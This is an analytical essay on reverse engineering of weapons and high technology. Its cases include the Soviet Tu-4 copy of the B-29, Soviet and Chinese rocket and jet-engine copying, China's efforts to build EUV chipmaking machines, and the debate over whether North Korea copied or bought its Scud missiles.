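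Soviet factories had a poor record of building complicated aircraft to a consistent standard. During the war they had built simple ones in huge numbers, often with untrained workers, and the air force had overlooked many defects. When it tightened its inspections after the war, about 400 faulty Yak-9s, partly wooden fighters far simpler than the B-29, piled up at a single factory. Given this record, the 59 Tu-4s waiting at Kazan are less surprising than the factory's delivery of 120 good ones the following year.

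### What the Soviet Union already had

Soviet engineers had been building American aircraft for years. To make the Douglas DC-3 airliner under licence from 1939, they had to abandon their usual methods and learn to shape parts from full-size templates. The Kazan factory used the same method for the Tu-4, making the templates in one of its new workshops. Dmitry Markov, who ran the Tu-4 project day to day, had already worked on adapting an American Vultee aircraft for Soviet use.

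Soviet pilots also knew American aircraft well. Lend-Lease had brought the Soviet Union more than 18,000 aircraft, mostly American, including 861 B-25 medium bombers. Ramp Tramp spent part of 1945 with the 890th Air Regiment, which flew nineteen B-25s, twelve B-17s and a B-24. The regiment had more pilots experienced with American aircraft than any other Soviet unit.

The B-29s also had manuals on board. Semyon Reidel, the naval officer in charge of the first flights, read English and used them to teach himself to fly the aircraft. He and his technicians went through the cockpit with a dictionary and relabelled every switch. According to Weapons and Warfare, the manuals later went to Tupolev's bureau. Soviet intelligence had gathered photographs and stolen technical papers on the bomber before any of the aircraft landed, and a defector claimed after the war that it had obtained partial sets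 of blueprints as early as 1943. If the defector was right, the engineers had some help that they could not have got from the aircraft.

The factories had plenty of machines and workers, though they were losing some of the latter. Soviet industry had built more than 40,000 aircraft in 1944, and by the middle of 1946 its aviation plants had received 66,000 machine tools, presses and other machines from Germany. The three B-29s were still essential because they provided working examples of a remote-controlled turret, a bombing radar and a large pressurised cabin of a kind nobody in the Soviet Union had made. But a country without the licences, factories and trained pilots could have done little with the three aircraft beyond flying them.

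### Whether Aircraft 64 would have been quicker

When Stalin ordered the copy, he also cancelled Aircraft 64, a long-range bomber that Tupolev was already designing. Its design, which existed by August 1944, had a planned range of 6,500 kilometres with four tonnes of bombs. The Tu-4 could carry only three tonnes for 5,400 kilometres. According to Kerber, Tupolev thought his own bomber would be better than the B-29 and at first considered copying foolhardy. But nobody had built Aircraft 64, and designers' early estimates tend to be optimistic.

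Copying the B-29 is usually thought to have been much faster than designing a new bomber. According to Ingenium, the Soviet long-range air force did not expect a Soviet-designed heavy bomber to enter service until the early 1950s. The Tu-4 entered service in quantity in 1949, and by 1950 nine regiments had 32 Tu-4s each. Based on those dates, copying saved between one and four years.

The Soviet Union had struggled to develop and mass-produce its own heavy bombers. The four-engined DB-A spent four years in testing and was out of date when production began, so the factory stopped after five aircraft. The Pe-8 did better, but factories built only 89 in five years. A later design, Aircraft 64, was already behind schedule in 1945 and lacked suitable bombing and navigation equipment.

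The lack of equipment complicates the comparison between Aircraft 64 and the Tu-4. Equipment was also the main cause of delay on the Tu-4, which suggests that a finished airframe for Aircraft 64 would have had to wait for a radar and instruments. Soviet engineers could have copied those from the B-29 and fitted them to Tupolev's own airframe, which he would probably have preferred. That combination is a fairer alternative to compare with the Tu-4 than Aircraft 64 as it stood in 1945. Since both bombers would have needed the same equipment, copying the airframe as well may have saved little time.

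The strongest reason to think that Stalin chose the faster course is that copying let him start production before any Soviet-built example had flown. Kazan had its drawings thirteen months before the Tu-4's first flight and built some sixty aircraft before the air force accepted any. This would have been reckless with an untried design, because a serious fault in the wing could have made all the tooling useless. But Ramp Tramp was flying throughout, so the engineers knew that the wing worked. Aircraft 64 would have needed a prototype and many test flights before anyone could be that confident, and testing of the DB-A had shown how long that could take.

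## Where copying stalls: rocket engines, jet engines and chipmaking machines

The Soviet engineers who copied the B-29 did not have to copy its engine, because they had a suitable one of their own. Engineers who had no such alternative have struggled for years to copy engines and other demanding parts, even when they had the original, its drawings and some of the people who built it.

### Rocket engines

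Germany began firing the V-2 at London in September 1944, three months after the first V-1s. The V-2 was a ballistic missile. Its engine burned for about a minute, and the missile then coasted to its target. American engineers flew their copy of the V-1 three months after the parts arrived, but the Soviet Union needed about five years to copy the V-2. The Soviet copy, the R-1, first flew successfully in October 1948, and the army accepted it in November 1950.

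*Can a North Korean ICBM Be Prevented?* (Elleman and Werk, 2016) reports that the R-1 performed worse than the V-2, although Soviet engineers had the German design and production documents, the production line and many of the German experts. Wernher von Braun and most of his senior staff had gone to the United States, so the Soviet Union did not get the most experienced people. But Tupolev's bureau had no help from Boeing, and the air force still accepted its first Tu-4 less than three years after the decision to copy the B-29.

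Experience probably explains much of the difference. Soviet factories had been building aircraft for years before the B-29s landed, including some American designs, but nobody in the country had built a large liquid-fuelled rocket. The V-2's engine also burned nearly nine tonnes of alcohol and liquid oxygen in about a minute, and one bad weld could destroy it on the launch pad. The captured production line could not supply the steels, valves and seals that the Germans had bought from firms all over Germany, so Soviet plants had to learn to make their own.

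Elleman and Werk know of no confirmed case in which a country has reverse engineered a whole ballistic missile. Their standard is high, since it excludes the R-1, which worked well enough for the Soviet army to adopt it. And they had a reason to stress failures, because they were arguing that North Korea had probably not copied its Scud missiles. But they also cite China, whose engineers copied two later Soviet missiles with the help of documents and Soviet scientists, and again the copies were worse than the originals.

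Iraq tried to copy the engine of the Soviet SA-2 anti-aircraft missile and largely failed, even though it had between 50 and 100 engines to measure, according to Elleman and Werk. Fifty specimens are enough to estimate the spread of a dimension to within about 10%, so Iraq was not short of measurements. It later built a short-range missile, the Al Samoud 2, around SA-2 engines that it already had or bought abroad, which took far less knowledge than making new ones.

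War, sanctions and weapons inspectors disrupted Iraqi missile work for years, so lack of skill may not be the only reason for the failure. India may have built a modified version of the same engine, but only after years of failed attempts.

Engineers test-fire rocket engines many times, and the finished engine shows only part of what they learned. By March 1968 Soviet engineers had fired engines of one family, the RD-250, about 1,860 times on test stands and 310 times in flight. Rocket Lab, a small modern launch company with a much smaller engine, reached its 500th ground firing ten days after its first successful launch. When a firing goes wrong, engineers may add a bracket or thicken a wall. Someone who takes the finished engine apart can see that change but not the failure that led to it. A copier can skip many of these tests because the design is sound, but it still has to fire enough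 of its own engines to find the faults in its welding and casting.

The United States never built the RD-180 rocket engine, despite years of help from Energomash, the Russian company that designed it. American companies began buying the engine in the 1990s for the Atlas rocket, and the original plan was to make it in the United States as well. The RD-180 drives its turbine with hot, oxygen-rich gas, which can set fire to many metals. Soviet engineers had learned to build engines that survived this gas, which American designers had mostly avoided using.

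However, this case is better evidence about price than about know-how. Atlas rockets flew only a few times a year, so an American production line would have made a handful of engines at great expense while Energomash was selling working ones. Congress restricted the purchases after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but the United States still did not copy the engine. The Atlas's successor, Vulcan, has a new American engine and first flew in January 2024. American engineers might well have managed a copy if Washington had paid for one. But a rich country that had the designers' help chose to buy the engine and later replace it, which suggests that copying it would have been expensive even with that help.

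### China's fighter engines

A V-2 engine had to run only once, but a fighter's engine has to survive hundreds of hours of hard use. A copied fighter engine may produce the right thrust on the test stand and still be useless to an air force because its blades crack too soon.

China learned to build jet aircraft by producing Soviet designs with Soviet help between 1950 and 1960. After the two governments fell out, Chinese factories kept making and slightly improving the same aircraft, and engineers used reverse engineering to fill gaps in the documents, according to INSS's *Buy, Build, or Steal*. Reverse engineering worked because the factories already had the know-how to make most of the parts.

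The next generation of engines was much harder. China began developing its own, the WS-10, in the 1980s. Hackaday's *80 Years From Invention, China Is Struggling With Jet Engines* (2020) repeats reports that the designers may have started from the CFM56, an airliner engine China had bought from the West, but the evidence is thin. From 1992, however, China certainly had the AL-31, the Russian engine the WS-10 was supposed to match, because it came with the Su-27 fighters Russia sold to China. Chinese engineers could take one apart. They also had experience building the Su-27 itself. China agreed to produce 200 under licence but stopped after about 100 to make its own version.

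Nearly twenty years later, the WS-10 was still not ready. Cheung (2011) noted that China had claimed a few years earlier to have mastered the engine's development, but had not begun serial production and still had to import Russian engines for its fighters. According to Hackaday, early versions of the WS-10 fell well short of the AL-31.

China also asked to buy the newer engine of the Su-35 fighter by itself. Russia refused, so China bought the whole aircraft, and Warrior Maven's *China's Air Force Is Powerful, But There Is One Giant Problem* calls it plausible that China would try to reverse engineer parts of it. Russia presumably judged that the money was worth the risk. Its engineers had seen how little the AL-31 had helped China, and they may have expected China to need another twenty years.

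The need for reliability probably explains the delay. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) says that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that is the risk on each flight, an air force with a hundred such fighters, each flying 200 times a year, would have 20 engine failures annually. To get the risk well below that, a factory has to make thousands of blades with almost no bad ones, and it can find the last few causes of failure only by running many engines for a long time.

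China's most advanced fighter, the J-20, flew with a version of the WS-10 at the Zhuhai air show in September 2021, about 29 years after the first Russian AL-31 engines arrived. The WS-10 had been unready in 2011, and it became good enough for the J-20 because Chinese engineers got better at making engines over the next ten years. A new specimen can hardly explain the improvement, since they had been able to study the Russian engine throughout.

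Some of that ability came from methods they could not have learned from any specimen. ISIC's *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) describes two Chinese institutions that used lasers to build up a titanium disc and its blades as one piece, which saves weight. But the West had used digital engine controls, which the same paper discusses, since the 1980s.

### Whether imitation has become harder

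*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) gives the best-known general explanation for such delays. It argues that weapons have become so much more complex that catching up by copying is now harder. A modern fighter has far more parts than an old one, the parts affect one another in more ways, and a copier needs a much larger range of skills and suppliers to make them work together. Scholars of international relations had usually assumed that a rising state benefits from coming late, because it can use the leader's research without paying for the leader's mistakes. Many also thought that globalisation and computer hacking had increased this advantage.

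The Gillis mainly compare Germany before the First World War with China today. Britain's *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete, entered service in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service less than three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in December 2005. The J-20, the Chinese fighter that most resembles it, entered service in 2017, more than eleven years later, and the Gillis doubted that it was the F-22's equal even then.

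China also had help that the German navy lacked. Hackers stole data on American stealth fighters in 2007, 2009 and 2011, as the Gillis note in a passage reprinted in The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023). But the J-20 first flew in January 2011, so the 2011 theft came too late to shape the first prototype, and the 2009 theft probably came too late to change much of it.

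Germany and China started with different industrial abilities, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of complexity. In 1906 Germany made more steel than Britain and already built good battleships, so it had about as much absorptive capacity as a copier could need. In 2005 China could not yet mass-produce a modern fighter engine. This must explain some of the difference between Germany's three years and China's eleven. A fairer test would need a copier that started level with the United States, and almost none exist.

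The Gillis' argument also applies only to the most advanced weapons. A summary of it at Harvard's Belfer Center makes the strong claim that imitation no longer saves time or money. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Shahed drone, whose shape and general idea American companies copied cheaply. The claim is more convincing for jet engines, because Chinese engineers had the original and still had to repeat much of the work.

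In the autumn of 2019 the journal printed two replies, by Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh, with an answer from the Gillis, in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). The dispute is hard to judge because a rival can gain a great deal from an imitation that is worse than the original. A J-20 that would lose to an F-22 in single combat may still shoot down tankers and radar aircraft, and China can build more J-20s. The Gillis have a strong case that China has not matched American technology, but a commander in the Pacific may care more about how many J-20s there are.

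China's progress since 2019 fits a moderate version of the argument better than a strong one. The Gillis did not expect China to imitate advanced American weapons easily or soon. Two years later, China was flying its best fighter with its own engines, though the Gillis might reasonably say that three decades of work was neither easy nor quick. Their claim is difficult to prove wrong because they gave no date for "soon" and outsiders have no captured J-20 to fly against an F-22. Chipmaking machines provide a better test because it is easier to check whether a factory sells chips made on the new machine.

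### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

A lithography machine prints circuit patterns on a silicon wafer by shining light onto it from a patterned mask. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Many chip factories use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a layer of very pure water in the light's path to focus it further. A factory can make 7-nanometre-class chips with these machines by printing the same chip layer several times, though this takes more steps and spoils more chips. For the most advanced chips, factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines.

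An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Each droplet becomes plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius and gives off ultraviolet light, which mirrors direct to the mask and the wafer. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, which take months to produce. If a mirror were as large as Germany, its surface would deviate by no more than a tenth of a millimetre. It took ASML nearly two decades and billions of euros to get from its first working prototype in 2001 to a customer selling chips made this way in 2019. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019.

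At about that time, CSET's *The Chip-Making Machine at the Center of Chinese Dual-Use Concerns* saw "little chance" that a Chinese company would make an EUV machine in the foreseeable future. It reasoned that the company would have to start from scratch, without the tacit knowledge of ASML's tens of thousands of employees.

*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype chipmaking machine in early 2025. The machine produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. Two people with knowledge of the project said former ASML engineers had built it by reverse engineering ASML's machines. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

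The laboratory had hired people who already had some of the tacit knowledge. China had been recruiting semiconductor specialists abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Many of the recruits from ASML were recently retired engineers born in China. They worked under false names, and one recognised former colleagues who were doing the same. Reuters' sources thought that reverse engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers.

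The laboratory also had many parts. It salvaged some from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through companies that hid the real buyer, and used restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates disassembled and reassembled parts from EUV and DUV machines. A camera filmed each desk, and anyone who reassembled a component received a bonus. The films would be a good record of how to disassemble a component, but not of how Zeiss had polished a mirror.

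Mirrors and other optics were the prototype's main limitation. A Chinese institute had made optics good enough for the machine to start working, but they still needed a lot of refinement. The engineers had also tried and failed to make the machine as small as ASML's, which is about the size of a school bus. Theirs was many times larger and filled most of a factory floor. On this evidence, the Shenzhen machine works on the same principle as ASML's and contains some of the same parts, but it is not a copy in the way the Tu-4 was.

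The second-hand parts also make it harder to judge how much China can produce. Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip* calls the machine a mix of disparate parts that is unfit for any manufacturing. A laboratory can build one machine from salvaged components, but it would need suppliers who could make those components new to build fifty.

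### Making the parts work together

*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2019 argument to these machines and argues that the biggest problem is making the parts work together. A mirror that performs perfectly on a test bench may fail inside the machine, where the laser gives off heat and the moving stage that carries the mask shakes everything around it. The stage accelerates like a car reaching 100 kilometres an hour in a fraction of a second. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, or about 700,000 including those inside its subsystems, and ASML has spent decades adjusting them to one another with about 5,000 suppliers.

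Engineers with a machine to copy can see the results of these adjustments but often not the reasons for them. The same is true of the fit of a single bearing, but in an EUV machine, one slightly wrong part may require changes to many others. Tupolev solved a similar problem by making hundreds of factories match their samples exactly. That approach would also make sense for an EUV machine if Chinese suppliers could match the mirrors.

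A captured fighter will fly with the right fuel and a few spare parts, but a stolen extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine might not make good chips for long without trained engineers and specialized supplies. Gilli and colleagues report that ASML keeps about 10,000 support engineers at its customers' factories, each of whom trains for almost a year before working alone. One of them prevented a breakdown after feeling a slight distortion in a cooling hose. The factory also needs light-sensitive chemicals, blank masks and inspection equipment that mostly Japanese suppliers have developed to work with ASML's machines. Lasertec makes nearly all the tools that inspect masks with EUV light.

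Tacit knowledge is a good explanation of why copying is slow, but it doesn't show how slow, and it can be used to explain any delay. Gilli and colleagues are also defending a thesis that two of them published in 2019. The CSET forecast relied on tacit knowledge too, yet within a few years former ASML staff had built a machine that at least produced the right light. People can carry tacit knowledge across a border. Gilli and colleagues reply that no single engineer knows how the whole machine works, and that hiring will at best help China with particular parts. The Shenzhen laboratory's results so far are roughly consistent with that.

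Secrecy probably makes the remaining work harder, because an engineer who doesn't know that another team's pump vibrates cannot design a mirror mount to cope with it. According to Reuters, Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates much of the programme, keeps its semiconductor teams apart so that they don't know what the others are doing. Tupolev, by contrast, put the Tu-4's main components on display.

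### Since the Reuters report

In June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that Washington believed a complete EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied it, arguing that nobody could move a 180-tonne machine and keep it running without the company noticing, and American officials published no evidence (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). ASML has an obvious interest in denying the claim, but its point about servicing is reasonable. Even so, a machine that did not run would still be useful to take apart.

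In July a Shanghai company reached a more solid milestone with the older technology, delivering its first five immersion DUV machines for chipmakers to test in their factories, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares this rate of five machines a year with ASML's 130. China is doing much better in equipment for etching wafers and depositing thin layers on them, so its difficulty doesn't extend to all chipmaking equipment.

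In October another Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, presented an EUV light source and claimed that 90% of its components were Chinese. If that is true, the source is better evidence that China could build such equipment in quantity than the Shenzhen prototype, which used salvaged parts. But *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the source gave only 15 watts and that the company was three to five years from mass production. ASML's machines needed about 250 watts before chipmakers could use them economically, because a weaker source exposes fewer wafers per hour.

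In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), two South Korean professors suggest other motives for the announcement. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggests that China wants to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. He recalls that China caused a stir a few years ago with an older type of lithography machine, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it for mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that Chinese research projects need to show results to keep their funding. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that the 15-watt figure is false.

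Estimates of how far China lags come mostly from people with an interest in the answer. In November 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, put China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). ASML's chief executive gave the same range in 2024, so either China has not narrowed the gap or ASML is repeating the figure out of habit. Fouquet also argues that a complete ban would push China to develop its own equipment, and a large lead supports his case for continuing to sell China older machines. In September a manager at Zeiss, which would lose its monopoly on the mirrors if China caught up, also put the gap at about 15 years, according to *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026).

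The independent study *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to predict Chinese DUV machines good enough for 7-nanometre chips around the mid-2030s and large-scale commercial use of Chinese EUV machines around the late 2030s. This is compatible with the 2030 target that Reuters reported, because the Shenzhen laboratory is aiming for a working chip rather than large-scale commercial use. ASML shipped trial EUV machines in 2006, thirteen years before anyone used EUV machines for commercial production.

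### Why more specimens did not help

Of these copiers, only the Shenzhen laboratory may have been short of objects to study. Iraq had dozens of engines, and China had Russian engines for decades. When a rival already has plenty to study, news that it has obtained one more example should hardly change an assessment of what it can build. Evidence that it has hired the manufacturer's specialists should matter more, at least for individual parts, and so should any sign that it has found a supplier for the part holding it up.

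The parts that are hard to copy leave little room for error, unlike the Tu-4's skin, which could be slightly thicker than the original, or the V-1's engine, which had to last only half an hour. A slightly worse EUV mirror spoils the chips, and a slightly worse turbine blade may break up inside the engine. Such parts also take a long time to test. A factory may have to run a part for months before it finds out that the heat treatment was wrong, and then it has to make a new batch and wait again.

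Most copiers could also buy the original, which gave them a strong reason to stop trying. The United States bought RD-180s, and China bought Russian fighter engines. Chinese chipmakers imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to Low and colleagues. A chipmaker that can buy from ASML will not willingly test an unreliable Chinese machine in its own factory, so the Chinese manufacturer misses the faults that a customer would find.

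Export controls therefore hinder the copier by denying it good equipment, but they also help it by giving its own manufacturers customers who cannot buy elsewhere. China could always buy more AL-31 engines while the WS-10 was failing, but it cannot legally buy an EUV machine. Its lithography programme may therefore move faster than its long history with jet engines suggests, although greater demand alone will not solve technical problems such as making better mirrors.

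## Telling a copy from a purchase: North Korea's Scud missiles

North Korea has exported hundreds of Scud missiles, but analysts have argued since the late 1990s about whether it copied them or bought them. Soviet archives record how Tupolev's engineers copied the B-29, but for North Korea's missiles, outsiders have evidence only from a few launches, some photographs and seized cargoes, and statements by defectors and officials. The answer affects what other governments should do, because North Korea can replace the Scuds it fires or sells if it makes its own, but a purchased stock will eventually run out unless the supplier sends more.

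The Scud-B is a liquid-fuelled ballistic missile that Soviet engineers developed in the late 1950s. It is about 11 metres long, weighs almost six tonnes, and carries a one-tonne warhead about 300 kilometres.

### The standard account

*A History of Ballistic Missile Development in the DPRK* (Bermudez, 1999) gives the fullest account, based partly on interviews with officials Bermudez could not name. By his account, North Korean factories learned to assemble Soviet and Chinese anti-aircraft and anti-ship missiles in the 1970s, and a few engineers followed a Chinese ballistic missile project until China cancelled it in 1978. The Soviet Union would not sell North Korea Scuds. Egypt had fallen out with Moscow, so it gave North Korea a few of its own Scuds in return for help in the 1973 war with Israel, and agreed to cooperate in copying them.

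Sources disagree about when this happened and how many missiles Egypt sent. Bermudez gives 1979 or 1980. *International Missile Trade and the Two Koreas* (Hayes 1993) cites reports that give 1976, 1981 and 1983. *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program* (Wertz and Lewis 2013, updated by Lewis in 2024) quotes a source that puts the transfer in 1982 or 1983 and the number of missiles at two.

North Korea had prototypes by early 1984 and fired six that April and September, three of which failed. Bermudez thinks the prototypes probably had North Korean bodies and fuel tanks but engines and guidance systems from original Scuds. If so, the flights used up six original engines, more than two Egyptian missiles could have supplied. Either Egypt sent more missiles, or North Korea already had another source of engines.

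Bermudez dates full production of the copy, called the Hwasong-5, to 1986. By 1989 North Korea was making the Hwasong-6, known in the West as the Scud-C, whose lighter warhead and body let it fly 500 kilometres. The Nodong followed in the early 1990s. It is about one and a half times as wide as a Scud and can reach Japan. Bermudez, whose account is the standard one, believes that North Korea built the Hwasong-5 with Chinese training and machine tools but no Soviet help, and then hired Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese engineers for the Nodong.

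### The export business

Iran's money helped start North Korea's missile business. Iran was at war with Iraq, which was firing Soviet-supplied Scuds at Iranian cities. In 1985 Iran agreed to help pay for North Korea's programme in return for an option to buy the Hwasong-5. According to Bermudez, a $500 million arms deal in June 1987 included 90 to 100 of the missiles. Iran fired about 77 of them in 52 days in 1988.

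The United Arab Emirates bought 25 missiles in 1989. Syria ordered the Hwasong-6, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments* lists a ship that left North Korea in January 1991 with 24 missiles and 20 launchers. It sailed round Africa to avoid inspection by the coalition then fighting Iraq. Bermudez puts North Korea's missile exports from 1987 to 1992 at 250 missiles and related technology, worth $580 million. At his price of $1.5 million to $2 million each, the missiles alone brought in $375 million to $500 million. Hayes notes that North Korea's armed forces largely fund themselves, so its generals had their own reason to keep exporting.

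In *Ballistic Trajectory*, Pollack (2011) used US government figures to reconstruct the whole market. Developing countries received roughly 1,200 missiles of this general class between 1987 and 2009, more than 40% of them from North Korea. But North Korea had delivered over 80% of its share by the end of 1993. Pollack found no deliveries of complete missiles to the Middle East in the next five years, and only small ones later.

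These figures are rough, and most are rounded to the nearest ten. North Korea is not listed separately, so Pollack credited it with everything in a leftover category in which it seemed to be the only seller. The figures also don't show whether the country that shipped a missile had built it.

The American-led effort to intercept such cargoes, the Proliferation Security Initiative, began in 2003, a decade too late to explain the decline. Pollack attributes it mainly to falling demand. Iraq's missiles did not save it from defeat in 1991, while Western aircraft and cruise missiles impressed its neighbours. The United States also pressed its Arab allies to stop buying from North Korea. Some customers no longer needed complete missiles because North Korea had sold them the equipment to make their own. Iran and Pakistan went furthest in making their own, while Egypt and Syria seem to have shifted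 mainly to buying parts and materials.

North Korea's sales of production equipment give the standard account some support, but less than they appear to. A country that merely resells missiles has no production line to sell. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the plant North Korea helped set up in Iran began by assembling missiles, which takes much less process knowledge than making engines, and Pakistan seems never to have made engines for its version of the Nodong.

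### The case for a purchase

Robert Schmucker, a German aerospace engineer who had inspected Iraq's missile programme for the United Nations, began arguing in the late 1990s that North Korea's missiles were really Russian. In *The DPRK Missile Show*, Schmucker and Schiller (2010) found it hard to believe that a country with an economy between the sizes of Costa Rica's and Burma's had quickly and flawlessly copied one missile after another. The Soviet Union had plenty of Scuds. One factory could make 300 a year, and another had been designed to make 1,000 a year in wartime. Production ended in 1987, the year North Korea began exporting missiles.

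Other specialists have reached similar conclusions. In *Characterizing the North Korean nuclear missile threat*, Schiller (2012) compared the evidence with five hypotheses about the programme and rejected the usual one. Elleman and Werk think North Korea more likely bought finished Scuds or a licensed production line. Of the two purchases, only the production line would let a country that learned to run it go on making missiles without its supplier.

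The Soviet army adopted the R-1, a copy of the V-2, so a missile can be copied, though slowly and with a lot of help. Schmucker and Schiller weaken their case by calling this impossible. They also say that reports of success should be dismissed as disguised sales, which would rule out any evidence of a successful copy.

The purchase theory is also hard to reconcile with events in the 1980s. In 1987 the Soviet Union was arming Iraq and refusing to sell Scuds to Iran. If the missiles Iran received that year were Soviet, then either Moscow was secretly arming both sides or somebody had removed about a hundred six-tonne missiles without its consent. According to one report from the period, still unconfirmed, the Soviet Union sent North Korea about 240 Scuds between 1985 and 1988, and about 100 of them went on to Iran. Pollack pointed out in Arms Control Wonk's *What Is North Korea Capable Of?*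 (2009) that specialists in Miass, the Russian city where the Scud's designers worked, did not start taking outside jobs in large numbers until 1990, so unemployed Russian engineers may explain some of North Korea's later missiles but not the Hwasong-5.

### Counting the flights

The number of test flights is the critics' best evidence. The table shows how many times North Korea had flown each missile before its first known or reported delivery abroad. The Musudan, which came later, is a longer-range missile based on the SS-N-6, a Soviet submarine missile. The first three rows are based on Bermudez, and the last is based on Wertz and Lewis.

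| Missile | Earlier flights in North Korea | First delivery abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-5 (Scud-B) | 6, of which 3 failed | Iran, July 1987 |
| Hwasong-6 (Scud-C) | 1 | Iran, January 1991 |
| Nodong | 1 | Iran, 1994 |
| Musudan | 0 | Iran, 2005 (reported) |

Even these small numbers are uncertain. Schmucker and Schiller count three flights in 1984 and another in 1986. Bermudez traces the claim of a 1986 flight to a South Korean minister's remark, which he thinks referred to the 1984 tests. In 1990 something seems to have exploded on a North Korean launch pad. Bermudez thinks it was a Nodong. Hayes, citing leaks to the American press, describes a failed test of a modified Scud, which was probably the same explosion.

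The North Koreans could have learned very little about reliability from so few flights. Three successes in six attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 12% to 88%. A single success is even weaker evidence, because a missile that fails three times out of four could still pass its only test. According to Schmucker and Schiller, the early Soviet and American programmes flew each type about 100 times before deploying it, and experienced countries still need at least a dozen flights. Elleman and Werk point out that Iraq, while fighting a war, flew its modified Scud ten times before firing it at Iranian cities.

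Defenders of the standard account have some reasonable replies. The Soviet Union had already shown that the Scud's design worked, so North Korea needed flights only to check its own workmanship. Wertz and Lewis add that North Korea may rely on ground tests and computer simulations and accept a less reliable missile than other countries would. Iran's 77 launches in 1988 also served as a large trial, which Iran paid for as the customer.

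But Iran had agreed to buy before that trial. Its desperate need for missiles may explain why. Its purchase of the Nodong is harder to explain this way, because Iran was at peace when it took delivery, and the missile's only flight had covered 500 kilometres, less than half its supposed range. Iran had paid for much of the programme, so perhaps it was already committed. Otherwise, it must have had some reason for confidence that outsiders could not see. One such reason would be that the missile was a Russian design that had already been tested.

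### Looking at the failures

A factory learning to make a missile usually has many failures at first and fewer later, as the Americans did with their copies of the V-1. A country that buys finished missiles should have few failures from the start, apart from those caused by age or bad handling. An analyst should therefore look at the order of the failures as well as their number.

North Korea's three failures in 1984 look like those of a country copying a missile. The later Scud record is harder to interpret. Bermudez lists five North Korean tests of the Hwasong-6 as apparently successful, but three of them, in May 1993, went no farther than about 100 kilometres. North Korea may have shortened these flights on purpose, but American listeners did not pick up signals from the missiles, and without those signals nobody outside the country could tell whether it had.

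Customers' complaints are more useful. The Emirates disliked the quality of their Hwasong-5s and soon put them in storage. Syria had so much trouble with the Hwasong-6's guidance that it turned to China for replacements or upgrades. Iran was also unhappy with its Nodongs. By one account, eight Hwasong-5s exploded when Iranian crews tried to launch them in the war with Iraq, although Schmucker and Schiller know of no such problems. These reports count against the claim that North Korea's missiles worked as well as new Soviet ones. They don't prove that North Korea made the missiles, because a Soviet missile might also perform poorly after years in a warehouse.

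### Small differences and Cyrillic letters

A real copy normally differs a little from the original, because the copier has different materials and machines. The Tu-4's skin, for example, differed in thickness from the B-29's. The main reported difference between the Hwasong-5 and the Soviet Scud-B is range, which Bermudez gives as 320 kilometres for the Hwasong-5 and 280 for the Scud-B. But other writers give the Scud-B a range of 300 kilometres, and Schmucker and Schiller object that nobody has demonstrated the improvement. They analysed a video of an Iranian launch in 2006 and found that the missile's performance exactly matched the Soviet specification.

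In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a North Korean freighter, the So San, in the Gulf of Aden and found fifteen Scuds on their way to Yemen. Schmucker and Schiller compared photographs of the missiles with Soviet ones and could find no difference. The markings were in Cyrillic. Even the serial numbers on the jet vanes, small fins that steer the missile by deflecting its exhaust, followed the Soviet practice of reusing numbers from an earlier model.

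Markings are weak evidence by themselves. Tupolev's team copied even a repair patch, and a North Korean engineer ordered to copy a Scud exactly might well copy the lettering too. A match in many arbitrary details is stronger evidence, because a copier could have done each one differently. But the fifteen missiles were a tiny fraction of North Korea's exports and may not have been typical. The United States let the shipment continue to Yemen, so investigators probably had little chance to cut up a missile and test its metal. Such tests would have been a much better guide to where the missile was made than its markings.

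In 1999, Indian officials had searched another North Korean ship, the Kuwolsan, and found missile drawings, one of which gave the exact Soviet figure for the Scud engine's thrust. This is better evidence that North Korea had Soviet documents than that the missiles were Soviet, though Schmucker and Schiller treat it as evidence of the latter. Engineering drawings are essential for making the missiles, or teaching a customer to make them, but of little use to a dealer in second-hand ones.

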